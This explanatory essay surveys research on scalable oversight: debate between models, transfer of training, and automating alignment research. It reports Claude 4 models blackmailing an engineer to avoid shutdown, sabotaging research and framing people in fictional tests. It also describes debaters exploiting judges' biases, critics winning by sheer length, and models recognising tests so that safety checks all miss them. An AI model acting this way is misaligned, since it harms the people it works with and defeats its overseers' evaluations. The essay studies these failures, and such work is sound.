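In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models through debate. Two models argue for opposite answers, a person or a weaker model decides which is right, and the winner gets the reward. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth, and that a judge who could not find a flaw alone would recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

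*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which might be false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

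The gain of 16 points probably overstates the value of the debates. The readers began below the 50% they could expect from guessing, so a debate that only confused them into guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by about 9 points. Judging by the percentages, only 92 people seem to have taken part in this comparison, so a final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

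Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, a strong model answered a coding or logic problem, a critic reviewed the answer, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the two conditions are plausible.

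Kenton and colleagues used debate as the training signal. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured a solution, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak was small, but accuracy then stayed near that level, whereas it fell when the judge worked alone. This stability would be valuable to a developer who can't tell when to stop training without an answer key. Slower training may account for some of the stability, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on writing solutions. The critics also needed a word limit, because without one they won almost every time by writing at length, which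 the judge mistook for quality.

Debate can't correct a mistake that the judges can't recognise, and debaters can exploit biases that judges share. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read debates about detective stories and identified the culprit. In most debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit common biases, which shifted judgments towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The researchers gave this rhetoric to the side accusing an innocent suspect as often as to the side accusing the culprit. They kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect would probably be smaller in a less selective set.

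Adding more AI judges would help little, because even judges from different model families tend to share errors, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers could not otherwise have measured whether the judges improved. Kenton and colleagues consider the most critical open question to be whether the benefits extend to fields without such answers. A debate about car-free streets might help a judge understand the residents' reasons, but the verdict would still depend on the judge's own values.

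### Relying on transfer

Another approach is to train only on tasks with reliable answers and hope that what the model learns carries over to tasks without them. Developers could train a model on forecasts they can soon check, then have it predict the sea level in 2100. But good forecasts about next month don't guarantee good ones about the end of the century, and nobody could measure the difference early enough to correct it.

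Training that improves performance on tasks with one right answer can make models worse at other tasks. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. It tested how well the models adapted to examples in the prompt, for instance by predicting a person's opinions from that person's earlier answers. The instruction-trained versions were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On tests of general ability, they did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. The paper suggests that too much training on single-answer tasks may be one cause, but it did not test this.

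The researchers then trained base models on datasets in which many outputs are valid, such as survey answers from different people. In 14 of 15 comparisons on new multiple-choice tasks, the trained models gave higher probabilities to people's actual answers than the base models did, although accuracy mostly stayed the same. The training therefore transferred somewhat to new tasks, but these were similar to the training tasks.

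What a model learns from examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have. Two models then given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen. Checking every answer in the fine-tuning data would not have revealed which values a model would learn.

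### What carried over in "Teaching Claude Why"

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report some of the most encouraging evidence for transfer. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers measured how often models blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to stop:

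| Training data | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More data of that kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because the training data hardly resembled the tests. In the training conversations, a user faced an ethical problem and Claude gave advice, but in the tests Claude itself had to decide what to do. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests can improve the test score without fixing misbehavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas,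 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large dataset of this kind cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories related to blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

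The advice data had a standard of correctness, because Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. The method therefore depends on a document that people at Anthropic wrote, and on Claude's interpretation of it.

The tests also had uncontroversial answers, since hardly anyone thinks an AI should blackmail an engineer. The study shows that good behavior can transfer to unfamiliar situations, but not that a model trained this way would give good answers to questions that thoughtful people disagree about. Kutasov and colleagues add that they don't fully understand why the methods work, and that their tests can't rule out other kinds of misbehavior.

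### Can models learn to do alignment research?

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think alignment research will be especially hard to automate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) compares it with research on making models more capable, where researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust. Nobody can safely test a powerful model's alignment by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much the results reveal about the model's behavior in real use.

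They also have to combine the evidence. Suppose that each of three tests would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model can recognise a test, they will all miss it 10% of the time. A safety assessment that assumed independence would then understate this risk by a factor of 100, even if every individual result was correct.

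Experts can be wrong about such judgments for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Later experiments and theory corrected that mistake, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error. Training AI systems to produce research that wins human approval could make matters worse, because the remaining mistakes would tend to be the ones reviewers were least likely to notice. Copies of one model would also tend to share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues see transfer and better oversight methods, such as debate, as the leading options, but warn that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

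Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more optimistic. He argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that AI could do much of this work and use it to help automate the rest. He agrees that conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because people mostly have to judge it by thinking about it.

AI systems have already done well at alignment research that has a numerical score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes nine copies of Claude that looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. They raised the share of the performance gap recovered from 0.23, the best result with human tuning, to 0.97, for about $18,000. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI researchers developed training methods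 to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced all the targeted failures and also improved results on a benchmark that the AI researchers had not trained against. In both studies, the AI researchers could try an idea and see whether the score improved, but no such score exists for deciding whether a set of safety tests justifies releasing a new model.
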